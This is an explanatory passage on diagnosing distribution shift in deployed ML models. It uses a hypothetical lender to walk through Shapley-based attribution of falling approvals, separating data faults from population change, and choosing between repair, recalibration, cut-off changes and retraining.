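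To check the attributions, the researchers reweighted the data to change one conditional probability at a time, then compared the effect on the average prediction with that probability's Shapley value. For neural networks, the median correlation was 0.998. The researchers also adapted two older methods that pair each old case with a similar new one. The method that then clusters the pairs had a median correlation of 0.875, and the one that keeps only the seven inputs that changed most had a median correlation of 0.755. Both took about ten times as long.

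These results are encouraging, but the tests favored ShapShift a little. Its Shapley values are averages over populations with changed conditional probabilities, so a test that changes the same probabilities should agree with them. The researchers tested the other two methods by moving cases or replacing their inputs. They also trained every model on data from both sides of the shift, whereas a deployed model has usually been trained only on the earlier data. Its predictions for applicants unlike those in that data may be more erratic and harder to explain with a small tree.

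The formula requires 128 hypothetical populations for seven factors and about a million for 20, but a large tree can be simplified because the splits near its top affect the most cases and usually matter most. The researchers cut a tree with 1,000 leaves down to 15, which left 6.8% of the shift unexplained and took 1.12 seconds. An approximate calculation for the full tree gave the same five largest factors in the same order.

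### Different trees divide the same fall differently

The lender's tree tested employment first and income second. It could just as well test income first, assuming nobody without a job earns $50,000.

| Order of splits | Factor | Reference | Current | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment first | Share of applicants with a job | 80% | 75% | −2.51 |
| Employment first | Share of these earning $50,000 or more | 62.5% | 53.3% | −2.49 |
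| Income first | Share of applicants earning $50,000 or more | 50% | 40% | −4.72 |
| Income first | Share of the others with a job | 60% | 58.3% | −0.28 |

Both trees account for the full five-point fall, but one attributes half of it to employment and the other almost none. They differ because a higher earner who loses their job also stops earning $50,000, and the tree that splits on income first counts this as a change in income.

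So the lender can't report that employment accounted for 2.5 points of the drop without saying which tree it used. Bewley and colleagues similarly say that an honest presentation always shows all the factors, because the value of each depends on the others. The lender should choose an order for the factors that fits how events affect its applicants. After layoffs, employment should come first. The lender should then keep the same tree from month to month, because searching for the best tree every month could change the explanation even when the applicants hadn't changed. It should replace the tree only if the unexplained share becomes large.

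The lender cannot tell from these numbers why the employment share fell. The failed payroll feed described earlier would produce the same 2.51 and 2.49 points as real layoffs. A surrogate tree can also split on an input that the model never uses. If people without a job tend to apply on their phones, the surrogate might attribute lost approvals to phones. The lender can test for this by changing only the device in some past applications and checking whether the scores change.

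ShapShift can't calculate a conditional probability for a group with no members, so the lender still has to report a new marketing channel separately.

### Explaining an average or the approval rate

ShapShift explains a change in an average, so its results depend on what the lender averages. If scores spread out around the same average, as in an earlier example, a lender who analyzes the average score will find no shift to explain, even though the approval rate changes.

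The lender can solve this by replacing each score with 1 if it approves the applicant and 0 if it declines them. The average is then the approval rate, which the worked example uses. Bewley and colleagues describe this conversion for any model that sorts cases into classes. However, it misses applicants whose scores drop from well above the cut-off to just above it, so the lender should analyse the average score as well.

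The unexplained share also can't be calculated when shifts cancel out. If marketing enquiries lower the average score by six points and higher incomes raise it by six, the Shapley values still show both effects, but the unexplained share is a fraction of the total change, which is zero. The lender has to look at the unexplained part in points instead.

Shanbhag and colleagues can also divide up the Wasserstein distance, which measures change in the whole distribution of predictions. For two samples of equal size, it is the average absolute gap between predictions of the same rank. If every prediction used to be 1, and half are now 0 and half are 2, the average prediction hasn't changed but the distance is 1. The distance doesn't show whether predictions rose or fell, and a change far from the cut-off counts as much as an equal change next to it.

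### Monitoring feature attributions

Several commercial tools monitor feature attributions, which divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. For example, if an applicant's predicted default risk is 9% and the average is 6%, credit enquiries might account for +4 points and income for −1. SHAP, a common way of calculating attributions, applies the Shapley formula with inputs as the factors. The tools check whether attributions in production differ from those in the reference data, which they can do without knowing outcomes.

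*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a case at Google, where both authors worked. In October 2019, an alert showed that one input to a content recommendation model had suddenly become less important, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. An infrastructure migration had left the input missing for many cases. An engineer quickly retrained the model, which recovered its accuracy by relying more on two other inputs.

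Google's tool compared the average absolute attribution of each input, which ignores whether the input raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose income adds two points to the scores of half the lender's applicants and subtracts two from the scores of the other half. If income later subtracts two points from everyone's score, the average score falls by two points, but the average absolute attribution is still two.

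Amazon's tool compares rankings. As AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains, it lists the inputs in order of their importance in production and calculates:

- NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the training order

Here a is an input's attribution in the training data, and f′ᵢ is the input ranked i-th by attribution in production. In an invented college admissions example, test scores, grades and class rank have training attributions of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05, and the order reverses in production. The result is 0.69, and the tool raises an alert below 0.90. The formula uses only the order of the production attributions, so if all three were half their training values, the result would be the maximum of 1.

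AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers on July 30, 2026. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* still lists attribution monitoring, in a version available only as a preview.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems by comparing the whole distribution of attributions. They train a classifier to distinguish reference attributions from production attributions, so an AUC well above 0.5 means the inputs now affect the model differently. The classifier's coefficients show which inputs are responsible. In experiments with artificial data, attributions stayed the same when an input the model didn't use shifted, but changed when two inputs became correlated, which KS tests on the separate inputs missed. The attributions also revealed two shifts that cancelled out in the predictions.

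This last result is useful as a warning, but it shows that attribution monitoring doesn't measure what the lender wants to know. It can raise an alarm when the approval rate hasn't changed, and the AUC can't be converted into a number of lost approvals. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't detect concept drift.

Stable attributions do not prove that a model still works well. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to two inputs in COMPAS, a US data set on reoffending. Among people in the protected group who did not reoffend, the share whom the model wrongly classified as likely to do so rose from 38% to 70%. Age, one of the two inputs, was not among the five most important before or after the noise was added. The researchers compared only rankings, so they could have missed changes in the size of the attributions. They recommend combining several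 monitors, but their combination raised an alert in every reported experiment, and they did not test how often it would do so without drift.

The attributions may also become less accurate. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied an unchanged fraud detector to four successive periods of card payments. To test the attributions, Ozechi replaced the five inputs ranked most important with typical values and measured how much the score changed. The change shrank by 9.1% from the first period to the last, while the ranking of inputs stayed largely the same. This decline is small and comes from one data set and one kind of detector. It could also partly reflect inputs moving closer to the typical values.

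### Dividing a change in accuracy

When outcomes arrive, the lender can also investigate why its predictions became less accurate or its losses rose. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. This relation can be compared only for kinds of cases that occur in both periods, so the method constructs a shared population. If a kind of case has share p in the reference data and q in production, its share in this population is proportional to pq / (p + q).

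Suppose the layoffs made borrowers in every segment a third more likely to default, as in the earlier pessimistic scenario. A year later, the lender could divide the rise in its default rate into three steps:

1. Change from the reference mix of borrowers to the shared mix, with the old default rates. The overall rate rises from 4.4% to 4.6%.
2. Change to the new default rates, with the shared mix. The rate rises to 6.2%.
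3. Change to the current mix, with the new default rates. The rate rises to 6.5%.

About three quarters of the increase therefore comes from concept drift and the rest from the mix of borrowers.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) further divides both parts among individual inputs. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same two parts to look for subgroups in which performance has fallen especially far, since an average can hide them.

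A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, allows a finer division. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the mechanisms in such a graph, for example the distribution of age, or how vital signs depend on age. They tested this on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained on data from the Midwest and used in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age. Age was a plausible cause because the researchers had deliberately removed older patients from the Midwestern data. When they put more older patients into the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%.

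The causal graph has to come from outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two graphs, one with X causing Y and the other with Y causing X, lead to the same change in error. The right attribution depends on the graph, but data on X and Y alone generally can't show which graph is correct.

The table compares what the main methods need.

| Method | Change it explains | Data it needs |
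|---|---|---|
| ShapShift | Average prediction or approval rate | Inputs and model outputs from both periods |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | Average or distribution of predictions | Inputs from both periods, and a model that the operator can run on altered inputs |
| Monitoring of feature attributions | How much each input contributes to predictions | Inputs from both periods, and access to the model |
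| Cai and colleagues | Accuracy or losses | Inputs and outcomes from both periods, with enough similar cases in each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy or losses | As above, plus a causal graph with every variable in it recorded |

A lender that buys its scores from another company can use ShapShift to explain a fall in approvals without access to the model, because a surrogate tree needs only the inputs and the scores or decisions the lender has already recorded.

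## Telling a data fault from a real change in the population

ShapShift divides the drop in approvals the same way whether people have lost their jobs or a payroll feed has failed. To find out which happened, the lender needs evidence outside the model's inputs and scores, such as logs, raw records and payslips.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. The most common complaint, found in 31 of them, was the difficulty of locating a problem's root cause among many connected components. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause.

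### The order of the investigation

The lender should check its own systems before it looks for outside events. Logs and counts give quick, definite answers, whereas someone can nearly always find a news story that fits a fall in approvals. Faults are also common. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries, and faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of them. (Most participants were engineers and data scientists, who may notice faulty data more readily than changes in the market.)

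The investigation starts by confirming that the approval rate really fell, which includes checking its denominator. Suppose a website bug submits 971 declined applications twice. The lender counts 5,650 approvals out of 10,971 applications, so the rate drops to 51.5% although nobody has received a different decision. Counting each application once rules out duplicates as the cause.

Next, the lender rescores the stored inputs from the reference month with the current model and cut-off. If it again approves 56.5%, neither the model nor the cut-off explains the fall. This check doesn't cover the code that turns raw data into inputs, so the lender also lists every release and configuration change made shortly before the fall. One team in the focus groups spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the way it loaded source data. The team recorded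 configuration versions but had no automatic way to match them with shifts in the data.

The lender then looks for missing values, old data and failed joins. It has to distinguish a failed request to the payroll feed from a successful one that finds no record of the applicant, because people who have lost their jobs may not have payroll records. It should check the age of every table in the chain, not only the last one. One focus group described a table that failed to refresh, which left a second table built from it missing part of its data.

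The values can be wrong even if all these checks pass, so the lender asks its suppliers whether they have changed any definitions, such as which enquiries the credit bureau counts.

The lender can test its own conversion code by comparing the raw data with the inputs computed from it. After the payroll failure, about 1,000 application forms show a higher income than the model received. Some faults remove whole records, which leaves no mismatched values to compare. Another team discovered after a few months that one of its filters had excluded a quarter of its data. Counting records before and after each step would reveal this. If the raw and computed values agree and no records are missing, any remaining fault must have entered before the lender stored the raw data.

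Splitting the shift by source, channel and region helps because faults tend to follow technical boundaries, such as one payroll provider or one app version, while layoffs follow regions and industries. One team saw predictions shift in every subgroup and took this as an early sign of an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in an upstream system. These patterns are only a rough guide, since a recession can affect every group and a broken form may affect only one channel. Comparing applicants who use the old and new versions of an app on the same days is more informative, because outside events should affect both groups.

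The lender looks for outside events, such as layoffs, a rival's closure or a public holiday, only after this. An event that fits the timing doesn't rule out a fault, but the lender can check a small random sample of the 2,500 applicants recorded as not employed. If the payroll feed failed, 500 of them have jobs, so about six in a sample of 30 should be able to send a recent payslip, and the chance that none could is about one in 800.

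Finally, the lender replays the affected cases, scoring them again with the earlier pipeline or corrected data. With complete payroll data, it approves 800 of the 1,000 higher earners instead of 300, and the overall rate returns to 56.5%. If the rate rose only to 54%, half the fall would still need an explanation. Layoffs and a feed failure can happen in the same month, so the lender shouldn't stop at the first fault it finds.

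| Check | After layoffs | After the payroll failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unique applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reference month under current rules | 56.5% approved | 56.5% approved |
| Payroll requests without an answer | 1% | About 11% |
| Forms that contradict the model's inputs | Few | About 1,000 |
| Where approvals fell | Areas with layoffs | Applicants covered by the failed feed |
| Payslips from 30 people recorded as not employed | Almost none | About 6 |
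| Approval rate after the replay | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Running an earlier version of the pipeline cannot undo a change made by a data supplier. If the credit bureau now counts marketing enquiries, the old and new pipelines will compute the same inflated count, so the lender needs the bureau to supply the count under the old definition.

### A sudden rise in retention offers

In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues work through a hypothetical investigation. A company predicts which customers are likely to leave and sends them retention offers. One week the number of offers rises by 22%, and the marketing department can't explain why.

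The team can't check the model's accuracy yet because it won't know for a month which customers have left. The latest retraining job finished successfully four days earlier, so the model should be up to date, although the job could have been faulty. The average values of the activity inputs have dropped, and less active customers look more likely to leave, which would explain the extra offers.

The team considers outside explanations first. The customers' ages, which affect activity, haven't changed, and there was no public holiday. A competitor's campaign could have drawn away particular groups, such as young adults, but activity has dropped in every segment.

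The team then traces the activity inputs back to a table of customer sessions. It finds a chat message announcing that a new version of the app's software kit records each session's length in a new field, in milliseconds. The old field still exists, but the new kit leaves it empty on about 35% of events. The code that computes activity drops any session without a length, so customers look less active than they are.

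Activity, scores and offers all return to normal when the team replays data from before the release. Leest and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the release caused the problem. The replay does show that the current code and model work properly on the old data, so a faulty retraining job is unlikely. But the old data would also produce normal scores if customers had really become less active that week. A stronger test would be to fill the empty field from the new one, convert the units and rescore the current week. If offers were still 10% above normal, the team would have to look for a second cause.

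The team would probably have found the fault sooner by counting empty values in the sessions table than it did by searching for outside events.

### System maps

The team in this example could trace the activity inputs because it had mapped its system in advance. One part of the map describes the customers, including important segments, the likely causes of activity and churn, a holiday calendar and possible events such as a competitor's campaign. It also sets limits on valid values, such as a maximum of 168 hours of activity per person per week. The other part describes the technology, including which tables feed each input and how old the model is. A bot forwards chat messages about changes to those tables.

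Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose turning such maps into causal diagrams that software can search. An overview shows the main parts of the system, and each part opens into a more detailed diagram that includes operating conditions, such as the age of a table. The search has three steps:

1. Find the part of the system where the shift starts. If the inputs are stable but the predictions have shifted, for example, the alert goes to the team that runs the model.
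2. Open the diagram of that part and look for the component responsible. If a stale table explains the shift, the search is over.
3. If the data had already shifted when they entered the pipeline, look for an outside cause, such as a service outage that kept customers away.

Shapley values can measure how much each point in the diagram contributed to the change. The search can still end without an answer. If activity has fallen but none of its known causes has changed, the reason may be an undiscovered fault or an outside event missing from the diagram.

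Such a map takes a lot of work to maintain, because every team has to update its part whenever the system changes and coordinate with the other teams. Existing tools can map data pipelines automatically, but usually only at the level of tables or columns. The full method requires tracing individual records through to decisions, across systems that run on different schedules. Leest and colleagues describe tracking individual records as an open problem. They expect faster investigations to justify the effort, but they haven't tested this and leave controlled experiments and case studies to future work.

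The focus groups provide a little evidence that diagrams of data transformations help teams find faults. Only two of the seven groups had one, and none used causal diagrams in production. One team with a diagram quickly found the filter that had shrunk its sample. The team that spent two weeks on its search had no diagram, but its fault may have been harder to find. Evidence for monitoring methods is thin in general. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that presented a method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine reported a test in live production.

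The hypothetical lender could start with a one-page list of the ten inputs its model relies on most. For each input, it would record the supplier, the source table, the steps that compute it, the person responsible and the date of the last change.

A causal diagram can also be learned from data. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) does this with time as one of the variables. Drift enters through the inputs linked directly to time, and other inputs may have changed only as a result. This could show the lender that incomes fell because employment fell, but not whether people lost their jobs or the payroll feed failed.

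AI agents can do some of the searching for a fault's cause. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents on 21 kinds of fault in 83 data environments. Across seven proprietary models, an average of 18% of the correct answers lacked the evidence needed to support them. So a lender that uses an agent should ask for the evidence along with the answer, and confirm the cause with a replay.

### Counterfactual model testing

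The lender also can't reliably estimate the damage from a shift until it knows the cause. In the one-input example, a rival's closure and marketing enquiries cause the same shift in the recorded inputs. Importance weighting, which weights old cases by how common their kind has become, gives a default rate of 6.0% in both cases. That is right for the rival's closure but too high for the marketing enquiries, where the true rate is still 4.8%. A method that assumed only the records had changed would give 4.8% in both cases, which is too low for the rival's closure.

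In their study of counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues demonstrated this problem with data from a music-streaming service. The model predicted which subscribers would leave, and the researchers estimated its F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of predicted departures that are correct, and recall is the share of actual departures that the model predicts:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

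They lowered the recorded activity in three ways. To simulate changed behaviour, they increased the share of less active users in the data. To simulate a failed join, they set activity to zero for a random half of the users. In a third version, they did both. The table shows how far, on average, each estimate was from the true F1 score.

| Cause of the lower activity | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Assuming no change |
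|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Failed join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Importance weighting assumes that users with a given recorded activity leave as often as before. That assumption held when behaviour had changed, but not after the failed join. Many users with a recorded activity of zero were still listening, so they were much less likely to leave than the inactive users in the old data.

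Optimal transport pairs current users with old ones and assumes that the old outcomes still apply. This is roughly right when a join fails, because a missing record doesn't make anyone leave. But when users actually become less active, more of them leave, so the assumption is wrong.

The assumption of no change did best when both changes happened together, but probably by luck. The two changes seem to have pushed the F1 score in opposite directions, since otherwise the error should have been larger than for either change alone.

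The researchers' own method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases:

1. Log how the pipeline produces each input, for example whether a join succeeded, how old the data were and which version of the code ran.
2. Reproduce any new faults on old cases with known outcomes. If a join that used to work now fails for 30% of users, delete the joined data for 30% of the old users and fill the gaps as the production software does.
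3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only data that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The restriction in step 3 keeps the method from treating a data fault as a change in the population. If activity data are faulty, for instance, the researchers can reweight by age and country.

They tested the method by adding simulated faults to real data, including the streaming data, Lending Club loans and the twelve data sets of TableShift, a public benchmark. The table gives the average errors in hundredths of the F1 score.

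| Data and simulated fault | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing data | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| TableShift, altered definitions | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Streaming, missing data | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Streaming, outdated data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Streaming, altered definitions | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
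| Loans, missing data | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loans, altered definitions | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

On the TableShift and streaming data, the combined method's errors were about a quarter to a third smaller than those of the best alternative in the table. On the loans, it was no better than assuming that nothing had changed. However, it estimated the accuracy of the loan predictions well, with an error of 1.5 percentage points when data were missing, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. Importance weighting and optimal transport were nearly as good, with errors of 1.8 and 1.6.

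The method requires a pipeline that keeps the logs described in step 1. The main experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault and had all the data needed to reproduce it. In another test, with four simultaneous faults, errors grew when the engineers knew about fewer of the faults, but the combined method still beat importance weighting as long as they knew about at least one.

Real faults may also be harder to reproduce than simulated ones. The missing data in the experiments affected users at random, whereas a real failed join might affect mostly new customers. The pipelines were fairly simple, and the researchers have not yet tried the method in a working company. The method can also miss changes unrelated to the known faults. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled in week 8, and the method missed the sharp drop in the model's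 performance.

### Which fault to repair first

The same method can estimate what a repair would achieve. If V is the model's performance, the gain from repairing fault j is:

- Gain from repairing j = V(current population, all faults except j) − V(current population, all faults)

During the twelve-week test, the streaming service had as many as five faults at a time. In week 6, the join to user profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed table of payment types mattered more. In week 9, amounts in the wrong monetary units did by far the most damage, and the combined method correctly ranked this fault first. Without the adjustment for the current population, the estimated effect of repairing it was slightly harmful.

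A repair can even lower the chosen measure. In week 12, restoring the outdated activity data would have improved precision but reduced recall enough to lower the F1 score. The lender should therefore check more than one measure before concluding that a repair is useless.

The lender can measure the effect on its own decisions more simply by correcting the inputs for one fault at a time, rescoring the applications and counting how many more it approves. Suppose the enquiries lower every score by six points and the cut-off is 640 on the points scale used earlier.

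| Fault | Files affected | Approvals lost per month | Days to repair | Monthly approvals regained per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device type missing | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marketing enquiries counted | 100% | 400 | 8 | 50 |
| Payroll feed fails | 10% | 500 | 2 | 250 |

A lender that ranked repairs by the number of files affected would fix the payroll feed last, even though that repair recovers the most approvals and takes only two days.

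The gains from separate repairs don't simply add up. For example, an applicant affected by both the payroll failure and the marketing enquiries would score 645 with correct records, but scores 639 after the payroll repair, which is still below the cut-off. The lender should therefore recalculate the remaining gains after each repair.

### Which alarms engineers act on

Engineers ignore many alarms. One of the 18 machine-learning engineers interviewed for Shankar, Garcia and colleagues' *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) admitted to ignoring most of them and guessed that "90% of them aren't immediate". The engineer could remember only one alarm in years that had required getting up at night. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first two periods on call, so new staff now shadow experienced colleagues until they recognise the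 usual patterns.

Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alarms themselves instead of silencing them, because they can learn something about the state of the system even from a false alarm. Many teams had more bug reports than they could handle, so they tagged the reports by priority. One engineer investigated only when there were "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers". This resembles ordering repairs by their expected gain, although the engineer judged the size of the problem informally.

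Six of the seven focus groups in Leest and colleagues' study monitored the model's predictions as a general alarm for faults further upstream. One team took a shift seriously only when several signals changed together, for instance when an input had more empty values and the predictions also shifted. This reduced false alarms, but it can hide a fault if another change offsets the fault's effect on the predictions.

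*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in which respondents complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds. Respondents wanted tools that report a problem and also recommend how to resolve it.

These studies report what engineers say they do, but not how many of the alarms they ignored were real. The lender can estimate this by fully investigating a random sample of the alarms it would normally dismiss. If it investigates 30 and finds no real fault, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten dismissed alarms are real.

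## Choosing a response once the cause is known

Once the lender knows why its approvals fell, it can repair its data, change its model, move its cut-off or leave everything alone. Leest and colleagues point out that a population change may call for retraining or recalibration, whereas a data fault calls for repairing the table or pipeline that caused it.

| Cause | Response | Main cost | How to check that it worked |
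|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Repair the source, rescore the affected applications | Days of engineering, some applicants already lost | The approval rate and the share of missing data return to normal |
| Population change that the model handles correctly | Leave the model and cut-off alone | Fewer loans | Missed first payments match the forecast in each segment |
| Ranking holds, but probabilities are off | Recalibrate | Little computing, but recent outcomes | Predicted and actual default rates agree for later loans |
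| Inputs and default are related differently | Retrain | A long wait for outcomes, then validation | The new model ranks later borrowers better than the old one |
| Few past cases resemble the new ones | Smaller loans or staff review | Staff time, lost business | Defaults among these borrowers stay within a set limit |

After the payroll failure, the lender should make new offers to the 500 people it wrongly refused, though some will have borrowed elsewhere by then. It should also correct the stored inputs, because a future model would otherwise be trained on records that show salaried people as having no income.

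Leaving the model alone takes little work but is hard to defend in a company that wants to lend more. The lender should therefore write down in advance what evidence would make it reconsider, such as two months in which missed first payments are a third above the forecast.

The last row of the table applies to the new comparison website. If staff spend 15 minutes on each of its 1,000 monthly applications, the review takes 250 hours a month. Reviewing only applicants close to the cut-off, or offering smaller loans, takes less time. The Federal Reserve guidance mentions similar limits on the use of a model that a bank urgently needs but has not finished validating.

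### Moving the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off is the quickest way to restore approvals. In the points example, moving it from 640 to 630 makes up for a 10-point fall in the mean score.

If a fault took 10 points from every applicant's score, lowering the cut-off by 10 points restores every old decision. For example, an applicant who should score 640 now scores 630. If the lender doesn't move the cut-off back on the day the fault is repaired, the approval rate will jump to 63.1%. If the fault affects only half the applicants, the lender will also approve about 320 people a month from the other half whom it would normally refuse.

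Now suppose the records are right and the applicants are riskier. The odds of repayment are 15 to 1 at a score of 640 and double every 20 points:

- Odds at score s = 15 × 2^((s − 640) / 20)

At a score of 640, the odds of repayment are 15 to 1, a default risk of 6.25%. At 630, the odds are 10.6 to 1 and the risk is 8.6%. Lowering the cut-off from 640 to 630 admits about 660 more people a month, with an average risk of 7.4%. If a good loan earns $320 after costs and a default loses $4,800, the lender breaks even at odds of 15 to 1. It would lose an average of about $58 on each extra loan, or $27,000 a month if 70% of these applicants accept.

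In a third case, scores stay the same but the odds of repayment halve at every score. The lender then has to raise its cut-off to 660 to keep the same risk.

| Cause | Cut-off that keeps the risk at 6.25% | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fault takes 10 points from everyone | 630, until the repair | 56.6% |
| Applicants are riskier, and scores show it | 640 | 50.0% |
| Odds halve at every score | 660 | 43.4% |

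The lender may still decide to accept more risk, but that is a change of policy and someone should approve it as one.

### Checking the effect on protected groups

A new cut-off, like a shift of all scores by the same amount, can affect protected groups differently. *FairSense* (2025), a study of fairness over time, notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending.

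Before changing the cut-off, the lender should rescore recent applications and compare approval rates by group. Suppose one group's scores average 660 and another's 620, with the usual spread. Raising the cut-off from 640 to 660 lowers the first group's approval rate from 63.1% to 50.0% and the second's from 36.9% to 25.2%. The gap narrows from 26.1 to 24.8 points, but the second group's rate falls from 59% of the first group's to 50%. The lender should report both the gap and the ratio, because the gap alone would make the change look like an improvement. It should also check whether people with the same score default equally often in each group.

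The effect of a change can grow over time. In an example from *FairSense*, people rejected by one lender apply to others, and the extra credit enquiries lower their scores further. A single check before the change would miss this, so the lender needs to repeat the check afterwards.

### Recalibrating without chasing noise

If the model still ranks borrowers well, the lender can correct the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking. Suppose the model predicts an average default rate of 4.9%, but 6.5% of borrowers default. Multiplying each borrower's predicted odds of default by about 1.35 raises the average prediction to roughly 6.5%. An old prediction of 7.6% then becomes 10%, so if the lender keeps its usual 10% cut-off, it will start to decline people whose old predictions were between 7.6% and 10%.

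Recalibration can also make the probabilities worse. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested it on models that predict ad clicks, using 40 million records from ten days. Corrections fitted on six hours of data removed up to 61% of the calibration error when a model was badly miscalibrated, but increased the error in about a third of cases. In a comparison of 36 cases, using 12 hours of data instead of six cut the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 to 3–5, but the number rose again with 24 hours.

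A thin sample spread over 12 hours kept 88% of the benefit with no more records than a single hour, so the amount of data was not the main reason. Most of the six-hour samples came from the evening, which may be a poor guide to the next morning. A lender would make a similar mistake by recalibrating on December's borrowers and applying the result in spring.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared yearly recalibration with an unchanged model on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration lowered the average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but performance seemed to vary more from year to year. With only nine years of data, that difference could be due to chance. The test also used the complete outcomes of one year's loans at the start of the next, when a real lender would still be waiting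 for many of them.

The invented lender could recalibrate sooner by using missed first payments, but a correction that reacts quickly also reacts to noise, as Upstart found in 2025. The lender expects 46 missed first payments a month, and this number typically varies by about seven, or 15%, by chance. If the lender scaled all predicted risks by last month's ratio of actual to expected missed first payments, a change of that size would move scores by about four points and the approval rate by 2.6 percentage points.

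It can damp these swings in three ways:

- **Longer windows.** Averaging three months reduces the typical chance error from 15% to 9%.
- **Shrinkage.** The lender moves its correction only part of the way towards the latest figure. The weight is the variance of real changes divided by the variance of real changes and noise together. If real changes are typically 10% and noise 15%, the weight is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.31.
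- **Limits on change.** The correction may move by at most 5% a month, whatever the latest figure.

The table shows the average correction if the true risk rises by a third and stays there.

| Method | Typical chance error | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month only | 15% | +33% | +33% |
| Three-month average | 9% | +11% | +33% |
| Shrinkage, weight 0.31 | 6% | +10% | +22% |
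| Limit of 5% a month | At most 5% in any month | +5% | +16% |

Small errors cost less than the change in approvals suggests, because the applicants affected are close to break-even. With the profit figures above, a cut-off four points too high costs the lender only about $4,000 a month. In Liu's simulated advertising auction, recalibration likewise changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Large errors cost much more because they also affect applicants far from break-even. The lender could therefore use shrinkage for routine corrections and let the credit risk manager approve a faster correction when other evidence, such as local layoffs, supports it.

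### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the full cost of retraining against the cost of the old model's mistakes. If retraining and validation cost $60,000, a new model that lowered the default rate by half a percentage point would more than cover that by saving the lender $84,000 on each month's loans. The expense therefore matters less than the risk that the new model is worse.

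*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining in response to two kinds of alarm. One alarm went off when the recent error rate exceeded a threshold. The other, a detector called ADWIN, went off when the error rate had changed significantly. Each policy could retrain a model only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the artificial data changed, for models that did not learn between retrainings.

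| Change | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error threshold performed worse mainly because it triggered retraining too early. When new models took effect quickly, it retrained an average of 11.7 times on noise before the change and never afterwards. A longer delay before new models took effect blocked many of these false alarms and raised accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% after a sudden change. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. The schedule also did best on LendingClub loans, but narrowly, with 70.4% against 69.2% for ADWIN.

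The fixed budget exaggerates the harm from early false alarms, because a real lender could usually pay for another retraining. But Dasari also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately, which favors alarms based on errors. An alarm based on input shift is an even weaker reason to retrain. In a fraud data set Dasari examined, 190 of 428 inputs had shifted, yet the model had not become consistently worse.

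Unnecessary retraining can do harm by discarding what a model has learned. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) used only artificial data to test models that learned continuously but restarted from scratch after each drift alarm. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in two. Restarting after a correct alarm clearly helped when the change was severe, but could do harm when it was mild.

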